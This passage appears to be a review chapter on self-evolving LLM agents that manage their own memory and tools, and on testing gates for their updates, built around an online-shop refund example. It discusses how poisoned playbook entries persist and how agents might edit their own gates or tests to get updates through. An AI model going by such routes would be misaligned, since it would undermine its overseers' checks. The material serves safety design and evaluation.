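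Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of deliberately harmful lessons. On FiNER, with correct answers available, a harmful reflection at every fifth step left accuracy at 76.1%, well above the 70.7% without ACE. Harmful reflections at every step reduced it to 66.7%. The first result is encouraging for ordinary errors, which average out over many questions. It is weaker evidence about attackers, who need only one harmful entry to stay in the playbook, such as a note that refunds requested by email need no check. Accuracy also does not measure whether an agent with a growing playbook still refuses what it should. A playbook that helps on one kind of task may not transfer to another.

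Long playbooks increase an agent's input costs. On the AppWorld test, ACE used more than twice as many input tokens as the plain agent. Zhang and colleagues answer that providers charge less for text a model has recently processed, and calculate that this discount cut ACE's input bill by 82.6% in a test with GPT-5.1. But that saving is relative to ACE's undiscounted bill, and the plain agent could use the same discount.

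### Memento and the choice of past cases

Memento stores whole cases instead of lessons and learns which ones are worth reading. One model, the planner, reads a few past cases and then splits a research question into smaller tasks, which another model carries out with tools.

Zhou and colleagues start from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts in steps, and add a memory to it:

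$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma, \mathcal{M} \rangle$$

- $\mathcal{S}$ contains the possible states, such as a question and the progress so far, and $\mathcal{A}$ the possible actions, such as plans.
- $\mathcal{P}$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, and $\mathcal{R}$ gives the reward.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.
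- $\mathcal{M}$ contains the possible memories. A memory $M$ is a collection of cases $c = (s, a, r)$, each recording a state, what the agent did and how it turned out.

The agent's policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\; p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability of picking case $c$, and $p_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ is the probability that the language model chooses action $a$ after reading that case. The overall probability of an action is the product of these two, summed over all stored cases. The language model stays fixed, so the agent can improve only by adding cases to $M$ or by getting better at picking them. After each step, the agent adds the new case to its memory, $M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{(s_t, a_t, r_t)\}$.

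Let $Q^*(s, M, c)$ be the total reward the agent can expect if it picks case $c$ now and picks well afterwards. Zhou and colleagues also reward some variety in the cases picked, and show that the best rule is then

$$\mu^*(c \mid s, M) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s, M, c)/\alpha}}{\sum_{c' \in M} e^{Q^*(s, M, c')/\alpha}}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means more variety. Suppose the shop's agent has two past cases with values of 0.8 and 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.3$ it would pick the more valuable one 73% of the time, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ it would do so 95% of the time.

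The working system is simpler. Because the planner uses past cases only to make a plan, Zhou and colleagues treat each choice as a single step whose reward $r$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. A small neural network $Q(s, c; \theta)$ learns to predict that success by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-r \log Q(s, c; \theta) - (1 - r)\log\big(1 - Q(s, c; \theta)\big)\big]$$

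The loss is large when the network confidently predicts the wrong outcome. After training, Memento gives the planner the cases with the highest predicted success instead of drawing at random. A similarity search would match a complaint about a broken lamp with cases about other broken lamps. The trained network could learn that a case about a broken vase leads to better plans, because the agent in that case asked for a photograph first.

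Adding the case memory raised the average F1 score on seven question-answering datasets from 59.9 to 66.6. When Zhou and colleagues collected cases from four of the datasets and tested on the other three, memory still added between 4.7 and 9.6 percentage points. This result is the best evidence that the cases help with questions the agent has not seen.

Learning which cases to pick added much less. After five rounds on these datasets, accuracy was 85.44% with the learned policy, 84.85% with a plain similarity search and 84.47% with no case memory. The version without case memory gained 5.8 points over the five rounds, slightly more than either version with it, so the rising scores are not evidence that the memory was accumulating useful experience. The results also don't show that memory is better than retraining. Memento beat agents retrained for such questions, but those agents used a model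 with 7 billion parameters, while Memento used GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

### SelfMem and control over the memory procedure

In ACE and Memento, people designed the procedure for writing and pruning. SelfMem lets the agent work out that procedure too. If $H$ is the record of past conversations, the finished memory is

$$M^* = \Pi_{\mathrm{agent}}(H; \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{F})$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is now the set of memory tools the agent can call and $\mathcal{F}$ is the feedback it gets from them. In most memory systems people write $\Pi$, the procedure that turns a history into a memory. In SelfMem the agent decides each step as it goes.

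The agent works with a transcript, which it can read but not change, and a workspace, which starts empty and can take any form, such as a customer profile or a timeline. It has tools for six kinds of work:

1. **Inspecting.** It reads the workspace and searches the transcript, including with database queries. A log shows it how many tokens it has used and what they cost.
2. **Changing the memory.** It adds, merges, replaces or deletes notes, and gives a reason for each change.
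3. **Reviewing.** A check flags notes that contradict each other, lack support in the transcript or contain outdated facts, and the agent can then revise them.
4. **Defining new procedures.** If the basic operations aren't enough, the agent can describe a reusable one, such as a routine for merging duplicate notes, and call it later by name.
5. **Testing itself.** It writes a question that a user might ask later, runs it against the workspace and the transcript, and sees whether the evidence turns up.
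6. **Recording changes to the system.** It logs what was wrong with its way of managing memory, what it changed and how it checked the change.

In the shop, the agent might write the test question "Which address did this customer give last?" and get back two addresses. It could then delete the old one, add a routine to find addresses that have been replaced, and log why it added the routine. If it deleted the wrong address, it could recover the right one from the transcript. When the model answers a question later, SelfMem gives it both the workspace and relevant passages from the transcript, with instructions to rely on the transcript where they disagree.

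Yang and colleagues tested SelfMem on BEAM, a benchmark with 2,000 questions about 100 long conversations. GPT-5.4-nano managed the memory and answered the questions, and GPT-5.4-mini graded most of the answers from 0 to 1. The strongest of the other methods was plain retrieval, which gives the model the five conversation turns closest in meaning to the question.

| Length of conversation | SelfMem score | Plain retrieval score | SelfMem cost | Plain retrieval cost |
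|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 0.504 | 0.339 | $0.98 | $0.55 |
| 500,000 tokens | 0.487 | 0.346 | $1.83 | $1.26 |
| 1 million tokens | 0.454 | 0.320 | $2.00 | $1.84 |

SelfMem leads by a wide margin at every conversation length, and on the longest conversations it costs little more than plain retrieval. Mem0, a commercial-style memory system, cost $18.83 at that length and scored 0.292. However, plain retrieval had only five turns of evidence to work with, and Yang and colleagues rebuilt most of the other methods in simplified form. They did not run SelfMem without the self-tests or without the tool for defining procedures, so how much these contributed is unknown. BEAM also tests only whether a model can answer questions about a finished conversation, so an agent could do well on it and still use its memory badly when deciding on a refund.

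In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues let the model revise its written strategy for managing memory, using only total scores and records of memory use from up to nine training conversations. On just 11 held-out conversations, the score rose slightly, from 0.472 with the original strategy to 0.497 with the final one. An intermediate strategy reached 0.510, but identifying it as the best requires the held-out scores, so 0.497 is the fairer figure.

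The strategy it settled on was to store only stable preferences and reusable procedures, replace notes instead of adding more, and usually keep no more than one or two. Zhang and colleagues recommend the opposite, a long and detailed playbook from which the model picks what it needs. The two findings may be compatible, since SelfMem can leave details in the transcript, while ACE has only the playbook. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* reports useful contexts from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens long, depending on the task. This supports letting the length vary, but doesn't show that an agent will choose it well.

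### Mem2Evolve and the combination of memory with new tools

A memory of past tasks can't help an agent do something it has no tool for, and an agent that writes tools without a memory may repeat its old bugs. *Mem2Evolve* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets both grow together. The system keeps lessons in one memory, and tools and descriptions of specialised agents in another. For each part of a task, it searches its stored tools and writes a new one only if nothing matches closely enough. Before writing a tool, it retrieves lessons from earlier attempts to build them.

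After the task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded and why. The system writes tests for each new tool, repairs the tool until it passes, and stores it. It also stores lessons from successes and failures, but these don't have to pass a test.

Across eight benchmarks, with GPT-5 as the model, Mem2Evolve averaged 70.24%. AFlow, the best method that evolves only through experience, averaged 58.44%, and Alita, the best that only creates tools or agents, averaged 63.78%. Cheng and colleagues report these differences as improvements of 11.80% and 6.46%, but the figures are percentage points, and the relative gains are about 20% and 10%.

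The comparison with AFlow provides little evidence about memory because AFlow, by Cheng and colleagues' classification, uses experience to improve its workflow but does not store it for later tasks. More than half of Mem2Evolve's lead also comes from GAIA, where many questions involve files or videos that an agent with only web search cannot open. Without GAIA, the lead is 5.4 points. The comparison with Alita slightly understates Mem2Evolve's advantage because the two GAIA totals appear to be averaged differently. Weighting the three difficulty levels equally for both systems would make the overall lead about 7.1 points.

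Mem2Evolve's average score fell by 10.28 points without tool creation, by 4.73 without the lessons for specialised agents, and by 3.13 without the lessons about tools. New tools therefore contributed more than remembered lessons, but the lessons made the tools better. On three benchmarks that require many new tools, 72.4% of tools passed their tests at the first attempt when the system could consult its lessons, compared with 53.1% when it couldn't.

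### What these methods hand to the agent

"The agent manages its own memory" can mean that the agent decides any of three things: whether a memory store exists, who may write to it, and what it contains. Papers often treat these as one decision, but the shop could let the agent control the contents of one store without letting it create another.

| Method | Whether the store exists | Who may write to it | What it contains |
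|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Developers set up a playbook | Developers let the model propose entries, which fixed code adds | The model writes the entries, and fixed code removes duplicates |
| MemToolAgent | Developers set up a store of past tasks | Developers have a program add the entries | Developers fix the format, and the model writes the critiques |
| Memento | Developers set up a bank of cases | Developers have a program add every finished task | A fixed rule decides, and a trained network picks which cases to read |
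| SelfMem | Developers set up a transcript and a workspace | Developers let the agent write to the workspace only | The agent decides what the workspace contains and how to organise it |
| Mem2Evolve | Developers set up one memory for lessons and one for tools and agents | Developers have a program add lessons, and add tools that pass their tests | The model writes the lessons, tools and agent descriptions |

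In all five methods, people decide which stores exist and who may write to them. The experiments therefore support letting an agent control what its stores contain, but they did not test agents that open new stores or grant write access to other agents. The shop could let its agent manage each customer's notes as SelfMem does and still keep the general lessons read-only.

Control over a store's contents can still give an agent a lot of power, depending on the kind of store. A bad note in SelfMem's workspace may mislead the model, but a bad entry in Mem2Evolve's tool store is code that the agent can run, so permission to write there is also permission to install tools. Cheng and colleagues run that code in a sandbox, and acknowledge that this makes the system unsuitable for work that needs direct access to a user's files or unrestricted network access.

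## The case for testing every change before it is kept

Mem2Evolve tests each new tool before storing it, but stores written lessons without testing them. Supporters of testing every change would test the lessons too. They would let an optimiser or the agent itself propose updates, as long as every update passes a test before it is kept.

A bad update can do much more damage than a bad action. If the shop's agent wrongly refunds one lamp, the shop loses the price of that lamp. But if the agent saves its reasoning for the refund as a lesson, it may repeat the mistake with every similar customer and base later lessons on the same faulty reasoning.

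Success on one task is also weak evidence that a lesson is worth keeping. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a lesson after each task, then tested the lessons on other cases. Many lessons helped in new cases of the intended kind but did harm in cases that only looked similar. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. For example, "refund damaged items without asking for a photo" might be a good rule for a €10 mug and a bad one for a €45 lamp.

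### Usefulness and permission

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, break self-improvement into separate stages. After a task, the system collects feedback on what the agent did. A proposal mechanism turns the feedback into a set of candidate updates, and a selection rule picks one of them or decides to change nothing. An update operator then commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the chosen update. In symbols, the last two stages are

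$$\delta_t^\star \sim \pi_t^{\mathrm{evo}}(\,\cdot \mid \Delta_t, \hat{u}_t, c_t), \qquad A_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(A_t, \delta_t^\star)$$

- $A_t$ is the agent before the update: its model, memory, tools and workflow.
- $\Delta_t$ is the set of candidates, and $\delta_t^\star$ is the one that the selection rule $\pi_t^{\mathrm{evo}}$ picks.
- $\hat{u}_t$ is a usefulness score for each candidate, such as its success rate on test complaints.
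- $c_t$ is the evidence of safety and authorisation that a candidate needs before the system may commit it.
- $\mathcal{U}$ is the update operator.

Chen and colleagues insist on keeping the last two quantities separate, because an update can be useful without being permitted for wider use. If authorisation is a separate condition, no usefulness score can make up for failing it, even the score of the refund tool with no limit. However, meeting the condition shows only that an update complies with the controls someone has written down.

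The survey treats safety as a property of each change from $A_t$ to $A_{t+1}$, because a change can give old information more influence over what the agent does. Suppose a customer writes that banks require shops to pay refunds within 24 hours. In the conversation, this is only a claim. If the agent saves it as a note, it may later rely on the claim as fact. If the agent then writes a routine for paying such customers at once, it has turned the claim into an instruction, and if it saves the routine as a tool, it can use that tool to send money. The customer may have been honestly mistaken, and each step may have looked reasonable.

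Chen and colleagues follow such a chain by examining where the information is stored, what operation changed it, which safety property failed, where the failure appears, and whether anyone can contain or withdraw it. They also distinguish whether information may be stored from whether it may influence later decisions. The shop could keep the customer's claim in its records without letting the agent treat it as policy.

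### A full gate for the shop

Suppose the shop's agent proposes a skill for damaged goods. The skill looks up the order, confirms that the item cost less than €50 and issues a refund without asking for a photo. A full gate would work as follows:

1. A scanner lists everything the skill touches and compares it with what people have approved. This skill uses only order lookup and refunds, so it continues. If it raised the refund limit or opened a network connection, the gate would send it to a person.
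2. The gate installs the skill in a copy of the agent that uses a copy of the order database and a dummy payment service. The current agent and the copy both handle complaints about damaged goods that played no part in writing the skill.
3. Both versions handle complaints that the current agent already resolves well, such as lost parcels and exchanges. This is the test for regressions.
4. Both versions receive requests they should refuse, such as a refund on a stranger's order. The gate needs these tests even if nobody has attacked the agent, because learning from harmless tasks can weaken safe behaviour. It also needs legitimate requests that look suspicious, or a version that refused everything would pass.
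5. A rule written in advance determines whether the gate keeps the skill, narrows it and tests again, rejects it, or asks a person.
6. If the gate keeps the skill, it saves a new numbered version of the agent with the test results and preserves the previous version.
7. The shop monitors the new version and restores the old one if refunds or complaints go outside set limits.

The agent must not be able to edit the gate, its tests or its thresholds, because weakening them could be the easiest way to get an update through. Rolling back to the old version of a skill does not recover refunds already paid, and notes that the agent wrote while using the newer version may preserve its effects. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing material derived from a bad update, such as these notes.

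### Trying to refute a lesson

Tang and colleagues treat each lesson as a hypothesis. In their system, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution, a model must state when the lesson applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect to expect, and how to check the outcome. For the damaged-goods skill, the check could be whether the payment record matches what the returns policy allows.

The system applies the lesson temporarily and compares the agent's scores with and without it. By default, it uses eight tests on which the lesson should help, 16 designed to expose it as too broad, and 16 that the agent already passes. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the gate keeps the lesson only if

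$$\hat{G} \geq 0.03, \qquad \hat{P}_{\mathrm{fail}} \leq 0.05, \qquad \hat{D}_{\mathrm{reg}} \leq 0.01$$

- $\hat{G}$ is the average gain on the tests where the lesson should help.
- $\hat{P}_{\mathrm{fail}}$ is the share of tests designed to refute the lesson in which the score drops or the expected effect does not appear.
- $\hat{D}_{\mathrm{reg}}$ is the average loss on old tasks. It counts improvements as zero, so a gain on one task can't hide a loss on another.

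If a lesson helps overall but fails in one identifiable group of cases, the system narrows the lesson's conditions once and tests it again. After committing a lesson, it records violations and stops retrieving lessons that accumulate too many.

In one run, the gate kept 104 of 380 lessons. Another 101 were useful enough to pass but too risky, so a gate that checked only for improvement would have kept them. On average, these 101 lessons failed 22.8% of the tests designed to refute them. Removing those tests from the gate raised the rate of harmful updates from 3.6% to 10.6%.

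The gate also improved ordinary performance. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the agent completed an average of 78.8% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 68.2% for the best version of ACE. When a language model, instead of a program that checked outcomes, judged the lessons, the average fell to 74.1%. The shop would have to use a language model to judge any lesson whose outcome a program can't check.

The default tests are too few to guarantee a low failure rate. With 16 tests, one failure is a 6.25% failure rate, so a lesson has to pass all 16. But a lesson that fails in 10% of cases would still pass all 16 about 19% of the time. Tang and colleagues prove that a stricter gate controls the true failure rate if it uses confidence bounds and fresh tests for the final decision. To show with 95% confidence that a lesson fails in less than 5% of cases, the gate needs at least 59 tests without a failure.

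### Comparing updates that score the same

Running many tests won't help if the gate records the wrong things. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated room where an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. The existing verifier, which decides which updates to keep, checks only the task score and the number of steps. Four candidate programs each scored 50 in five steps, but two of them disturbed the sushi.

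If $r(u)$ is everything the verifier reads about update $u$, and $g$ is its decision rule, then

$$r(u) = r(v) \;\Rightarrow\; g(r(u)) = g(r(v))$$

The verifier has to make the same decision about both updates, whatever threshold it uses. The shop would have this problem if two refund skills both issued the right refund in three calls but only one checked that the order belonged to the customer.

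DoppelVet looks for an alternative update with exactly the same readings as the proposed one but visibly different behaviour. It runs both from the same starting state and asks a language model whether the proposed update adds a safety risk compared with the alternative. Models can favour whichever record comes first, so it asks again with the order reversed and averages the two scores. It then admits the update, rejects it, or abstains if it found no suitable alternative or the two answers conflict. Abstaining leaves the agent unchanged.

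An admitted update must also pass fixed checks. Before committing it, DoppelVet writes a receipt with the previous state, both updates, the tests, the score and the threshold. If monitoring later finds a violation, the system restores the previous state and checks it before the agent resumes.

Duan and colleagues tested nine models as judges, measuring the probability that each would rate a randomly chosen harmful update as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Comparison raised the average probability from 0.762 to 0.940 in the simulated rooms and from 0.681 to 0.826 for memories used in customer service. The strongest judges had little room to improve in the simulated rooms. Claude Opus 5 rose only from 0.994 to 0.996 there, but from 0.895 to 0.937 on customer service.

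Over ten rounds of updates, 30.4% of 464 programs got worse at some point with the original verifier. This fell to 6.7% with four critics that judged each update on its own, and to 0.4%, or two programs, with DoppelVet.

The gain was much smaller when an agent used the selected memories in 176 new customer-service conversations, where DoppelVet reduced rule violations from 40 to 34. When two memories led to different outcomes, DoppelVet chose the safer one in 16 of 24 cases and the original verifier did so in 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Duan and colleagues caution that preferring one update to another does not show that either is safe.

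### Repairing an update or doing without it

In *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), the Kicker Research Team describes a testing program that tries to repair failed updates to Kicker, a personal health assistant, before rejecting them. The team restricts self-improvement to changes in the assistant's written instructions. When a new version fails a test, the program repeats the test to confirm the failure. It then temporarily undoes parts of the change to find the instruction responsible. It makes up to two repairs, either by adding a standard clause or by having a model rewrite the text.

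To pass, the new version must complete at least five test runs. The risk score for its worst category of violation must be at most 0.1 and no higher than the current version's. It must also meet a usefulness requirement that accounts for cost, delay and how often the assistant asks for confirmation. A confirmed failure in a case marked as unauthorised disclosure blocks the update even after a repair. If no version passes, the assistant keeps its current instructions.

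The team tested two deliberately risky edits on three models. One told the assistant to accept reasonable offers on its owner's behalf, and the other pressed it to clear the inbox and share requested details. The gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts, 12 for risk and eight for lack of usefulness. On Qwen3-14B, adopting the edits without a gate raised violations from 21 in 140 attack runs to 39 with one edit and 55 with the other. The gate can therefore stop bad updates, but this test did not measure how many good ones it would accept, because both edits were bad.

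None of the 20 repairs with standard clauses passed verification. In a separate experiment, a model-written repair passed on GPT-5.6 Luna and reduced violations from 9 to 0 in 84 attack runs. The assistant also completed all 87 tasks safely, up from 78. A broad, hand-written rule about authority achieved the same results. When a requirement is this clear, an engineer may do better to write it down than to wait for the agent to learn it.

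*Safe Personal RSI* claims no statistical guarantee of safety. The repair experiment included only one case, repeated three times for each version, in which the owner had authorised the assistant to share health information, so it is a weak test of whether the repaired assistant now refuses too much.

### Good updates that a gate rejects

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, measured how many good updates safeguards reject. Their agents traded in a simulated market and revised their skills after each of five episodes. One group used open acceptance, and the other used safeguards that required an improvement and limited regressions. The researchers then tested every candidate update on unseen episodes that neither group had used to choose updates.

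| Measure | Open acceptance | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates committed | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that helped on unseen episodes | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Helpful candidates that the agent selected | 52.9% | 41.9% |
| Share of the possible gain that the agent achieved | 69.0% | 47.2% |
| Agreement between the selection tests and unseen episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |

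Lin and colleagues conclude that the safeguards worked mainly by accepting fewer updates rather than by recognising better ones. The last row supports this conclusion, although the threefold rise in the share of helpful updates suggests that the gate did more than reject at random. Elsewhere in the paper, they report somewhat smaller effects, with harmful updates down 3.3 points and missed improvements up 15.1 points.

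If the first two rows count the same decisions, the gate missed about 2.7 improvements for each harmful update it prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the update controls. A bad refund rule can easily cost the shop more than delaying three good ones, and the agent can propose a missed improvement again. For a change to the wording of the policy-search tool, the gate may do more harm than good. In the trading experiment, agents with safeguards did better on average in both familiar and changed conditions, despite the missed improvements.

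When the rules change, tests of old abilities can block useful updates. In one case, after the market changed, an agent proposed a skill that raised its score on the new task by 12.1 but lowered its average on earlier tasks by 2.9. The gate required fewer than 25% of the tests to get worse. The reported averages imply four tests, so one regression was enough to reject the skill. Similarly, if the shop shortened its returns period from 30 days to 14, an agent that had learned the new policy would fail an old test that expected a refund on day 20. Someone has to retire such tests when the policy changes.

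### How much a small test can show

Suppose the shop tests its agent on 40 complaints, and the agent's true success rate is 60%. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true rate by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{40}} \approx 0.077$$

or 7.7 percentage points. A score of 50% or 70% would not be surprising.

Detecting a small improvement takes far more complaints. Suppose an update raises the true rate from 60% to 65%. The shop wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If each version handles its own set of complaints, the number needed per version is about

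$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.65 \times 0.35)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The shop needs about 1,500 independent complaints for each version. With 40 for each, it could reliably detect only gains of roughly 26 points or more.

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this noise affects a real gate. The paper's system, Recuris, records an agent's progress on a task and uses that record to decide when to show the agent a stored skill. After failures, a separate agent works out whether the fault lies in the skills, the progress record, the rule for retrieving skills or the checks on completed work, and edits that part. The gate keeps an edit if it fixes the original failure and does not cause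 too many regressions on a small development set.

When Yu and colleagues ran the same memory twice on 10 to 14 development tasks, the difference between the two scores had a 95% range of about −12 to +11 points. The gate rejected 18 candidates, none with a development result they could distinguish from no change. Three of those rejected later did clearly better than the starting memory on 86 held-out tasks.

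Old abilities can also appear to break when nothing has changed. After accepted updates, the agent broke 4 of 42 development tasks (9.5%) that it had previously solved on every attempt. When it was rerun with its memory unchanged, it broke 25.9%. An agent that solves a task 93% of the time will pass four attempts in a row only about 75% of the time, so a task with a perfect record can easily lose it on the next run. If 12 such tasks each had an independent 25.9% chance of breaking, an unchanged agent would pass a no-breakages rule only about 3% of the time.

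The 9.5% figure does not show that the updates made the agent steadier. The gate accepted those updates partly because they did well on the same development tasks, so luck helped them pass.

In another run, Yu and colleagues recorded the development results but did not let them block updates. The gate would have rejected two of the three updates, but all three resulting memories scored 14.5 to 18.0 points above the starting memory on held-out tasks, at least as well as most memories from the gated runs. This was one short run, and each update still had to fix the failure that prompted it. The result suggests that testing on a small development set adds little when most proposed updates are good. In the trading study, fewer than one in ten openly accepted updates helped, so a gate had more unhelpful updates to reject.

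#### Pairing, selection and fresh tasks

The shop can get more information from the same number of complaints by giving each one to both versions. Some complaints are harder than others, and pairing prevents one version from looking better because it received the easier ones. Suppose only the new version succeeds on 10% of complaints and only the old one on 5%. The standard error of the 5-point difference is then

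$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 + 0.05 - 0.05^2}{n}}$$

Testing both versions on the same 40 complaints gives an uncertainty of 6.1 points, compared with 10.8 for two separate sets. The shop would need about 460 complaints, each handled by both versions, instead of 1,470 for each version. Pairing does not remove the model's own randomness, so the shop should also run each complaint several times.

Searching through many candidates creates another error. Suppose an optimiser tries 60 versions of the agent, about as many as a typical Meta-Harness run, and all have a true success rate of 60%. If their errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score will on average be about 2.3 standard errors above the truth. With 40 complaints, that is

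$$60 + 2.3 \times 7.7 \approx 78\%$$

The optimiser would appear to have gained 18 points when it had gained none. If all 60 versions handle the same complaints, some of the luck in their scores will be shared, and the winner's apparent lead over the others will usually be smaller.

Testing the winner and the current agent on held-out complaints corrects this, because the winner's earlier luck does not carry over and its expected score returns to 60%. Complaints stop being fresh once the optimiser has seen the results and tries again, so the shop could set aside new ones each month for final decisions. Even then, a test with a 5% false-acceptance rate would keep about five of every 100 useless updates.

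Tests of an agent's refusals also need to be large, because even rare failures can be serious. To show with 95% confidence that an agent wrongly pays a stranger in less than 1% of attempts, the shop would need about 300 independent attempts without a failure.

### Failures that the tests miss

Critics object that gating can catch only the problems it tests for. The damaged-goods skill could pass all seven steps if no test included a customer who falsely claimed that a lamp had arrived broken. Adding more tests of the same kind would not help. Lin and colleagues ran one saved trading skill 50 times on each of two unseen episodes. On the episode that resembled those the skill was learned from, it beat the agent that had learned nothing in 43 of 50 runs. On the other, where conditions had changed, it did worse than that agent in 48 of 50.

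Some failures also occur in parts of the system that the gate does not cover. Kicker's gate tests instructions, but in separate checks the team found two problems that better instructions would not have fixed. In the first, the software around the assistant passed on a request to save a draft although the owner had granted only permission to read. The simulated mail service refused the request. In the second, a deleted memory entry reappeared after 11 idle minutes because the assistant still had the conversation the entry came from.

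Small losses can also add up. The default gate in Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution compares each update with the current agent and allows an average loss of one point on old tasks. Twenty updates could each lose one point and still pass, leaving the agent 20 points worse on those tasks than at the start. A gate can prevent this by also comparing each update with a fixed early version.

Defenders of gating can reply that most of these failures would be at least as likely if the agent saved its updates untested. A gate can also include a search for what its tests miss, as DoppelVet does by looking for updates that score the same but behave differently. The shop can turn every failure it finds in use into a new test. These measures don't help with a dangerous update until a person or an automated system has come up with a test for it.

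For that reason, the most convincing version of this view combines the gate with a limit outside the agent that only a person can raise, such as the €50 cap in the payment service. The shop can then rely on the gate for changes within that limit, where a mistake costs at most €50 per refund. Mistaken refunds could still add up before anyone noticed, so the shop would also need a daily cap on total refunds.

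## Whether more tools and memory make an agent more reliable

Reliability here means success across repeated runs and on unfamiliar tasks. The online shop needs an agent that handles the same complaint correctly every time and can also deal with complaints unlike any it was tuned on. An agent can score well without being reliable, especially if the score is the best of several attempts.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, use a common measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a task succeeds. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ each time, then

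$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all succeed}) = p^k$$

With $p = 0.6$ and five independent attempts, an agent has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once and an 8% chance of succeeding every time. One success is enough for a programmer who can test five drafts and keep one that works. The shop should care more about the chance of succeeding every time, because it pays every refund its agent issues.

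### Nine optional features for a coding agent

Sengupta and Wang (2026), in *HARBOR*, describe what happened when a team at JP Morgan Chase kept adding published improvements to a working agent. The agent was a Python version of OpenAI's Codex running on a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. The team tested it on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues also used for Meta-Harness. Nine features each had their own switch:

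- A cache reuses the result of an earlier tool call when the agent makes a similar one.
- A memory index stores hints for later tasks that resemble past ones.
- A conversation compressor keeps recent turns in full and shrinks older ones.
- An experience library shows the agent records of past successes and failures.
- Two predictors guess the next tool call so that the harness can start it early.
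- A self-checker makes a second model call to review the answer, and may rewrite it.
- An output compressor replaces long tool results with summaries.
- A reflection module writes down a lesson after each failure.

| Configuration | Features switched on | Tasks solved, of 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | None of the nine | 15 |
| Round B | Cache, memory index, conversation compressor, experience library, one predictor | 17 |
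| Round C | Round B plus the self-checker | 13 |
| Round D | Round B plus the output compressor, reflection module and second predictor | 12 |

The "plain" agent already had about 30 other enhancements, so the experiment measured additions to a well-equipped harness.

In the logs from round C, most of the self-checker's revisions turned a correct answer into a wrong one, which helps explain what went wrong. Other developers had reported that a similar check helped Claude Sonnet, a stronger model, so the check's value seems to depend on whether the model can judge its own work.

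In round D, the output compressor ran before the cache saved its results, so the cache stored summaries instead of the original text. When the agent later needed a particular line from a file or a search result, that line was missing from the version it got.

The memory features had a different problem. Terminal-Bench runs each task in a fresh container, a sealed environment that it deletes afterwards, so features meant to learn from earlier tasks start with nothing to read. The reflection module wrote lessons in round D, but the harness never carried them from one container to the next. Nobody had connected the second predictor to the program that runs the agent, so it never started a tool call. Both features were switched on but neither could have helped, so someone looking only at the score would have concluded that the ideas didn't work.

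### Whether 17 is better than 15

Round B solved two more tasks than the plain agent, which is poor evidence for Sengupta and Wang's claim that it "cleanly beat" that agent. If two identical agents each had an 18% chance of solving every task, their totals would differ by two or more about three times in four. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes the totals somewhat steadier, but not enough to make a two-task lead good evidence. Sengupta and Wang put the 90% margin of error at about three tasks either way, while the formula they cite gives about six. They also concede that on these tasks the benefit of a filled memory is "not separable from noise".

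In two later runs, the features that were switched on never did anything, so the agent was in effect the plain one both times. Yet the agent solved 15 tasks in one run and 19 in the other.

A drop from 15 to 12 could also be luck. Sengupta and Wang say the gap between rounds B and D recurred in separate runs, but they give only one score for each round. The evidence that the additions did harm comes from the logs, where the self-checker spoiled correct answers and the cache returned incomplete text.

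Sengupta and Wang also count the tasks that at least one configuration solved, which come to 81 of the 89. They treat the gap between 17 and 81 as what a better choice of features could gain. But this total, like pass@k, rises with extra runs. Twelve runs of one unchanged agent with an 18% chance on every task would together solve, on average, about 91% of the tasks, which is also 81 of 89. Reaching 81 would take more runs if the tasks varied in difficulty. The best single run they report solved only 19.

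### Bayesian optimisation over the switches

Sengupta and Wang conclude that a program should choose the features. The full harness has about 40 switches and settings, which allow more than $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) configurations. One run on all 89 tasks takes around two hours and 1.5 million tokens. Bayesian optimisation suits tests that take this much time and computation. It fits a statistical model to the few results available, then uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to choose which configuration to test next.

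The optimiser, also called HARBOR, looks for the configuration $c$ that solves

$$\max_{c}\ \mu(c) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{cost}(c) \leq B, \quad \mu(c) \geq R_0 - \delta$$

where $\mu(c)$ is the true pass rate, $B$ is the most the owner will pay per task, $R_0$ is the plain agent's measured pass rate, and $\delta$ is the largest drop the owner will tolerate. It works as follows:

1. The program tries a varied set of configurations on eight tasks.
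2. It fits a model that predicts the pass rate of untried configurations. The model assumes that few switches matter and that their effects mostly add up, but it allows for pairs that interact, like the output compressor and the cache.
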